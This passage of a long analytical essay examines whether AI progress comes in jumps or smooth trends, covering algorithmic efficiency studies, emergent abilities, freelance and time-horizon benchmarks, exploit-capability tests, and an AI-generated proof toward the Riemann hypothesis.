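The yearly averages don't show how uneven the progress was. Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements". An algorithm family that became 50,000 times faster in one step and did not otherwise improve over 60 years would appear in their data as improving by about 20% a year.

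One example is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took about *n*³ steps for *n* numbers. Researchers reduced this to *n*², then to *n* log *n*, and by 1982 to *n*. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with hardware, which improved about 30,000-fold over 30 years.

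However, nobody could have used the first algorithm on a million numbers in 1977, because it would have taken more than 30,000 years at a million steps a second. With 1,000 numbers it would have taken about 17 minutes, and the best algorithm of 1982 would have taken a thousandth of a second. This is still a millionfold gain in five years on a problem small enough to run. But the slow method was the best available for only a short time, and the 1982 algorithm's running time already grows as slowly as possible, because any program has to read every number. The history therefore fits Christiano's claim that researchers usually find a decent algorithm soon after they start.

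The worst case can also be misleading. Quicksort, a popular sorting algorithm, can take about *n*² steps on an unlucky list but normally takes about *n* log *n*. Replacing it with merge sort would look like a huge improvement by the worst-case measure, but most users would hardly notice. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate methods, which researchers often use when exact answers take too long.

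### How much progress comes from jumps

Sorting makes the effect of problem size easy to calculate. Insertion sort takes up to about *n*² steps and merge sort about *n* log₂ *n*, so the gain is

*n*² / (*n* log₂ *n*) = *n* / log₂ *n*.

For 1,000 items, log₂ 1,000 is about 10, so the gain from merge sort is 1,000/10, or about 100 times. Hardware that improves 30,000-fold in 30 years gets about 41% faster each year, so a hundredfold gain equals 13 years of hardware progress (ln 100 / ln 1.41). The same change of algorithm equals about 3 years of progress for ten items and 31 years for a million. The gain passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold at about 250 items, so whether merge sort counts as a jump depends partly on how much data people have.

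In the forum exchange about sorting, Christiano guessed that around 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. He was measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, so if a program became a million times faster (10^6), jumps would account for a roughly fourfold speedup (10^0.6) and small steps for the remaining 250,000-fold (10^5.4). He thought the share from jumps would be even lower for problems that people care about more, and that whether a step counts as smooth or sudden should depend partly on how many people are working on the problem.

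He allowed for some exceptions. One was an algorithm, such as quicksort, that already works well in practice but has a bad worst case. Another was a user with a strict requirement. Suppose an old algorithm guarantees an answer at least 87% as good as the best possible one, and a new algorithm guarantees 92%. Most users would see a small improvement, but someone who needed 90% would go from having no fast method to having one.

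Christiano said he did not know the subject deeply, and the 10% is only a guess. It is close to the 16% that AI Impacts found on a logarithmic scale, but that figure comes from physical technologies that the researchers suspected of jumping. Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in the growth rate, so their data leave out the many small improvements that Christiano had in mind. Their results seem to contradict his guess, since a family of algorithms with only one or two improvements gets nearly all of its measured progress from jumps. To get better evidence, Grace proposed collecting old programs and running them on modern hardware. If researchers did this with problems of the size people were solving when each program was new, they could measure how much of the gain came from a few large steps.

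## Where the efficiency gains of language models came from

Researchers at MIT have tried something close to Grace's proposal with language models by rebuilding older designs and training them alongside modern ones. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. A model with a loss of *L* typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−*L*), so a loss of 5.3 corresponds to 0.5% and 4.4 to 1.2%.

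Developers can lower a language model's loss by using more computing power or a better method. One method has higher algorithmic efficiency than another if it needs less computing power to reach the same loss. If an old method needs 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and a new one needs 10¹⁸, the new one is three times as efficient.

### The smooth estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this would add up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, developers also increased the computing power they used about a millionfold.

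They fitted an equation of roughly this form:

*L* = *A* / (effective parameters)^α + *B* / (effective data)^β,

where the effective amounts are the real ones multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the date. The equation therefore assumes smooth progress. It can't show whether the 22,000 came from a hundred small improvements or two large ones, and Ho and colleagues said it was unsuited to measuring specific innovations. They also pointed out that no gain as large as 10,000 times appeared anywhere in their data.

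When they added a term for the transformer, they estimated that it improved efficiency as much as using 7.2 times the computing power would have, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the overall rate they found.

### Replacing one part at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a 1997 design that was common in language models before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, learning what to keep and what to discard.

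A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly, through a method called attention. It calculates a query *q* for the current token, and a key *k* and a value *v* for each token it can look at. Each of these is a list of numbers. The output is a weighted average of the values,

Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, with each weight *wᵢ* proportional to exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query. Tokens whose keys match the query best therefore have the most influence.

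Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each part of a layer, not those that leave it | 1.87 times |
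| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| A simpler way of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05 times |

Most of the changes gained less than 1.5 times, and together they gained less than the separate results suggest. Reverting four components at once should have made the model 3.55 times less efficient if the separate gains multiplied, but the difference was only 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the total gain was 7.9 times, compared with a predicted 21.7. (Earlier versions of the study put the total at 6.3 times.)

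The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

From published work, the team estimated that the improvements it hadn't tested raised efficiency by a further factor of less than 10. Together with the tested improvements, they would account for a gain of less than 100-fold, leaving more than 99% of the claimed 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

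### Gains that grow with computing power

They argue that most of the missing gain comes from scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the computing power used. They found this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, and the budgets are those reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

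| Loss reached | Transformer's operations | LSTM's operations | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 times |
| 4.4 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ | 26 times |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power because its loss falls faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that no model can get below a loss of about 1.9 on this text. With *C* operations, the loss above this floor is about 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067) for an LSTM and 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093) for a transformer. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss above the floor by 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the transformer. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the advantage grows as the transformer's computing power raised to 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

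The second scale-dependent improvement was a better way of dividing the computing budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. By the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this change reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and about 9.4 at 2 × 10²³. Part of the gain came from correcting a mistake in the 2020 recommendation, which later researchers traced to experiments with models that were too small.

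At 2 × 10²³ operations, which the study uses as the 2025 frontier, the gains since the LSTM come to

846 × 9.5 × 2 × 1.33 ≈ 21,400 times.

The transformer accounts for a factor of 846, and the better division of the budget for 9.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, add a factor of 2, based on a published estimate, and smaller changes to the transformer add 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for about 91% of the total. For the period up to 2023, the same method gave a gain of 6,930 times, which the 2026 revision reduced to 3,360.

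Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer keeps using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and increases the budget every year in line with the largest models. The model's measured efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress was much more disjointed than people had thought, with years of small changes between larger transitions. Their conclusion need not contradict Christiano's 10% guess, which was about jumps in results. Most of the transformer's gain came gradually, as companies spent more on training, so one large innovation could produce a smooth trend.

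### How far to trust the extrapolation

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, has largely accepted that scale matters. Writing for Epoch AI, he gave the new study considerable weight but objected that it extrapolates "heroically" from small experiments. The study's LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, but its conclusions extend to 10²³. Even the 26-fold advantage in the table required some extrapolation, because an LSTM would need 7.8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach that loss.

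Small errors in the slopes have a large effect on the total when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two slopes by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the total.

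The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but few have studied how to scale up LSTMs. Plain gradient descent long seemed hopeless for transformers until somebody found settings that greatly narrowed its gap with other optimizers, and better settings could also help LSTMs.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether a change of architecture alters the slope. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues showed that LSTM language models already improved along a regular curve as they got more data, so transformers did not introduce scaling laws. They found that changing the type of recurrent network or the training method moved the curve without changing its slope. A 2022 study of translation also found little difference in slope between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids, but a 2021 study of speech found a steeper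 slope for transformers. A change of slope therefore seems unusual, and the case that the transformer produced one in language models depends heavily on one set of small experiments.

At small scale the old and new estimates roughly agree. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes to Ho and colleagues an estimate of a 60-fold gain from the LSTM to the transformer, but they were quoting another study, which compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation program. Ho and colleagues' own estimate of 7.2-fold is close to the 4.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for an early style of transformer. The estimates differ mainly for large models. Ho and colleagues' equation gives the transformer nearly the same advantage at 10²² operations (6.6 times) as at 10²⁵ (7.2 times).

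Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 reply, argues that the study may understate the role of scale. The study treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two, but later papers estimate 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰, with the gain still growing with scale in both. These estimates differ widely, but both support the reply's argument. The reply also calculates that if training budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the 21,400-fold gain would have been only 155-fold, with nearly all of it still coming from the transformer.

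### Better data and newer training

None of these experiments tested the effect of better training text. Ho and colleagues' method couldn't separate better data from better algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues left data out because losses on different texts are hard to compare. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of the gain. He describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of bigger models and more data, and thinks algorithms have started to contribute more since then.

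A 2026 experiment, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports him for small models. It combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ training operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as multiplying computing power by 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest from a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages.

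These gains also overlap. The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, but that finding is about benchmark scores at one budget and doesn't mean that the savings in computing power multiply.

The experiment began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it could not measure the effect of switching to transformers, the largest change in the other study. The researchers think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb more poor text. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable.

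Hans Gundlach, the first author of the MIT study, is more doubtful about data. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he notes that a modern copy of the smallest GPT-2 needed only about a tenth as much text to match the original on one test. But the original was probably trained on the same text many times and used a poor ratio of text to parameters. He guesses that improving the text without changing its amount gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain.

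Progress since 2023 is harder to explain with any of these measurements. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and often train small models on the output of larger ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A critic replied that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computing power inefficiently. Ho guesses that the yearly factor is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He points out that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training budgets, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent designs.

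### A public record of small steps

The training contest that Kwa cited against Ruthenis is the best itemised record of small improvements. Contestants use the same eight processors and data to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) used an AI system to sort the records by where their ideas came from.

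| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6 times |

Borrowed and adapted ideas accounted for about 86% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Part of this was catching up, because the contest started from an old recipe and the early contestants mostly added known techniques. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The invention in that early record was Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted.

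The record also leaves out failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that didn't work before they cut the best time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026.

Gundlach calculates that this kind of progress amounts to a gain of about 1.6-fold a year. None of the contest's improvements clearly has the strong scale dependence he found in the transformer, and some probably work only in small models. The contest implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while his study's results predict only 2.85-fold, which suggests that the study missed something.

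### Whether the transformer was one step

The transformer combined parts that were mostly already in use. Researchers added attention to recurrent translation programs in 2014, and by 2016 others had used self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another. Shortcut connections, which also helped AlphaGo Zero, came from image recognition in 2015. The 2017 design removed the recurrent network and relied on attention to connect the tokens. It also ran several attention calculations in parallel and divided the match scores by √*d* to keep training stable.

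Removing the recurrence allowed more of the training to run in parallel, a benefit that a count of operations doesn't measure. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, but a transformer can process a whole training text at once, which suits graphics processors. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, makes a related point about the 2012 ImageNet winner, giving much of the credit to the thousands of engineers who improved chips, storage and software until somebody could do the "final assembly".

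The size of the transformer's jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Forethought reports that the MIT study's extrapolation gives the transformer an efficiency advantage of about 91 times over a plain LSTM at 2017 budgets. That is about four years of progress at 3 times a year (ln 91 / ln 3), but nearly ten at the contest's 1.6 times a year. Kwa's graph of language models' errors shows no such jump. One likely reason is that the transformer's immediate predecessors, unlike the plain LSTM, already used attention.

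This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a simple change of architecture can matter more than many refinements. It is weaker evidence that the change must contain something wholly new, since a skilled team in 2016 could have found most of the parts in published papers. It also doesn't test Hanson's view about accumulated detail, because comparing network designs leaves out the training text and hardware.

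The third view fits the transformer's history best, but nobody has tested it by training versions with and without attention, recurrence and the other parts. Such a test would take a lot of computing power, because in the smallest models the early transformer was less than five times as efficient as the LSTM. A team that had tried the right combination in 2016 with little computing power could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary improvement.

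## Whether steady training gains appear as sudden abilities

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it, but its abilities sometimes change abruptly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks that require such abilities, models did no better than chance up to a certain size, and beyond that size their scores rose sharply. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have expected the larger models to fail too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of emergent abilities.

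In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from strict scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted the results using measures that give credit for getting closer to the answer, and found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some discontinuities might be real.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose a model's underlying skill is

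*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*,

where *s* is its size, so that each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount of skill. If a test passes only models whose skill is above some threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one particular size, although the skill itself never jumped.

### Ten steps in a row

Many tasks have a threshold like this because they consist of several steps and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*.

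| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% | 3 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% | 69 |

An improvement from an average of 8 to 9.5 correct steps out of 10 looks modest when researchers grade individual steps, but when they grade whole tasks, the success rate rises from about one in nine to three in five.

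The leap still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, even though arithmetic explains it. A person would have to fix 89 of every 100 tasks with the 80% model, but only 10 with the 99% model. An employer could reasonably ignore the first model and give most of the work to the second. Schaeffer and his colleagues' argument is more useful for forecasting, since a developer who had tracked accuracy per step could have predicted the leap.

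Partial credit can also be the wrong measure, because a program with nine correct functions and one broken one may not run at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether a jump is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides counting correct answers, it measured the probability the model gave to the right answer and the error across all its probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. The improvement may have been gradual once it began, but someone extrapolating from the earlier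 flat results would not have predicted it.

Chance also affects when a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting each from different random parameters, and tested them on longer sums. The results fell into clusters of successes and failures. To check whether strict scoring had caused the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the loss on whichever token the model predicted worst, and the clusters remained.

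Suppose the share of models that learn a skill rises gradually with size, from one in ten small models to nine in ten large ones. Each model still either has the skill or lacks it, so a company that trains only one model at its largest size could see a sudden jump despite the gradual rise, and the timing of that jump would depend partly on luck.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced some sudden gains in ability to the model learning the attention patterns a task needed, meaning which earlier tokens to look at. The experiments used models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size.

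These findings are compatible with a smooth loss, because the loss averages over a huge number of predictions and any one skill affects few of them. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the results don't show that a large model would gain many important skills at once.

Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a model could suddenly pass a test when the weakest of the three became good enough, without learning anything wholly new.

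### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. Human judges count a result as a success only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

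Whether Fable 5.2 was a discontinuity depends on the scale used to measure progress. Measured in percentage points, the best score rose by 13.3 points in about seven and a half months, then by 25.5 points in the next five months. At the earlier rate, the second gain would have taken about 14 months, so Fable 5.2 was about nine months ahead of trend.

The result is different when scores are converted to odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds rose by a factor of 7.3 in the first period, from 0.026 to 0.19. At the same rate, they would have risen by a further factor of 3.8 in the next five months, for a predicted score of 41%, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 scored. Odds are probably the better scale here, because a percentage can't keep rising at a constant rate. On that scale, scores rose steeply and continuously, and Fable 5.2's lead over the two models at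 21% equals a little under four months of progress at that rate.

Two earlier scores are weak evidence of a trend, however. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, scored 4.17%, below the 6% or so expected from the same line. The Center for AI Safety also changed its testing method for the mid-2026 results. It added a second agent that criticised the first one's work, and it allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project, three times the usual limit. Part of the rise after Opus 4.6 could have come from these changes.

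The choice of grader can change a score even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, whereas human judges had given it 6.25%. Switching to the automated judge would have created a larger apparent jump than the one from Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, to Fable 5.

Work can improve a lot before it is good enough to accept. One project asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but still looked unprofessional, and none of Fable 5's three published examples would have been accepted. Even the November models fall short of some standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for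 its employees.

The ten-step calculation doesn't explain these scores well. If success mainly required a long run of correct steps, agents should fail more often on projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. They seem to be limited more by a lack of particular skills than by the number of steps.

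### Exploiting software flaws

Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in exploiting software flaws is a small discontinuity, since even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is above the trend.

Strict scoring cannot fully explain the apparent jump in ability, because Epoch AI found big gains on both all-or-nothing and partial-credit tests. ExploitGym gives credit only if the model gets a target to run code of the model's choosing. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities gained along the way, and the AI Security Institute scores attacks on its simulated networks by the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of those networks, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. That result alone might have been a threshold effect, but the gains on the partial-credit tests suggest that the underlying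 skill also improved quickly.

Some older tests did not show the difference because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on them. The choice of test can therefore hide a jump in ability or make a steady gain look like one.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz doesn't consider Mythos a break in the trend after allowing for the time that had passed and its greater size. But he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break, and that Mythos crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became dangerous. Epoch AI plotted skill against release date. Plotting it against computing power might show a smaller jump or none, but software maintainers have to deal with whatever abilities a model has when it is released.

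The evidence on finding flaws doesn't support a similar conclusion, because spending on the search rose along with the number of reports. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, which suggests that the earlier tools had already found most of the flaws it could detect.

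### Time horizons

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

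METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), based on 228 tasks, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6 times a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7 times a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17 times a year). Growth has accelerated, but METR's data show no single leap that accounts for the rise.

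The ten-step calculation suggests one reason why a horizon might double regularly. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially.

But purely random slips don't explain METR's results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every run, it would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks (0.5⁶). So the agent apparently had the skills for some tasks and lacked them for others, as on the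 freelance projects, and horizons rise partly as newer models acquire missing skills.

The estimates became much less precise in 2026. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that this already looked too low by March. With a doubling time of 131 days, growth from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 12 should have taken about five months. Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the central estimate was about two and a half months ahead of trend. But the bottom of the interval is no higher than Opus 4.5's horizon, so the result doesn't establish a discontinuity.

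METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the test tasks, and the best models now fail few. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

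The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through the easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so the graph probably exaggerates their progress in those years. It doesn't exaggerate their later rise to several hours in the same way.

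The general trend looks more secure than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. All except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration.

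Two straight lines gave the best predictions for those three, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. AI Impacts also found this pattern, a discontinuity followed by a steeper continuous rise, in many older technologies. By Epoch AI's figures, the leading models have gained 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. With a difference of 8 points a year, the faster pace could soon matter more than the initial jump.

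The cause of the break is less clear. Developers began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, as in AlphaZero) at about the same time as they let models write out their reasoning and use more computing power to answer, so Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration on the Capabilities Index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so reasoning models may not explain all of it.

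The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML, whose trend stayed steady, gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The newer training may have helped less under those conditions, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

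More of the new training did not produce another obvious leap in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that much larger training runs might take METR's horizon to eight hours by that August. Developers did scale up, and he estimated progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but he saw no very large jumps.

Progress then seems to have accelerated further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This too is a change in pace, not a leap by one model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes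 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faster progress came from many small improvements or a few important ones.

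## Whether AI's mathematical breakthroughs were built from known ideas

Mathematics is a good place to find out whether a breakthrough used existing components, because a published proof has to show its steps, while a company can keep its training methods secret. Experts can compare each step with earlier work and pick out any that seem new, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that the steps follow. The evidence still has gaps, because a proof doesn't show which attempts failed, and a step that seems new may have a precedent nobody has noticed.

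Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 AI-generated results that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Experts who analyzed the proof found hidden links between old concepts, rather than the new concepts mathematicians had long expected it to need. Alexander Dunn, whose methods the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

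### What the hypotheses state

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers, and all its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis puts every one of those at exactly 1/2. Computers have confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros, but no number of examples can prove it for all of them.

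The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that, for some fixed number τ above zero, no zero has a real part greater than 1 − τ. Until October 2026, nobody had proved this for any τ. OpenAI's longer proof gives τ = 1/8, so no zero has a real part greater than 7/8, and a shorter one gives τ = 1/12.

The gap matters because the zeros determine the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimate is off by at most about *x*^θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, a boundary at 7/8 limits the error to about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10⁴⁰. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker one.

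### How the proof works

The longer proof is 199 pages and the shorter one is 49. Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* that mathematicians concentrated on the shorter version and that several independently reconstructed its main argument. One summary takes about half a page.

The argument starts with the Möbius function, μ(*n*). It is 0 if some prime divides *n* more than once. Otherwise it is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Since

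1/ζ(*s*) = Σ μ(*n*)/*n*^*s*,

a zero of the zeta function would make the left-hand side infinite. If the running total of μ(*n*) up to *X* grows no faster than *X*^θ, the right-hand side stays finite for every *s* with a real part above θ, so there can be no zeros there. To prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one therefore has to show that the +1s and −1s cancel well enough.

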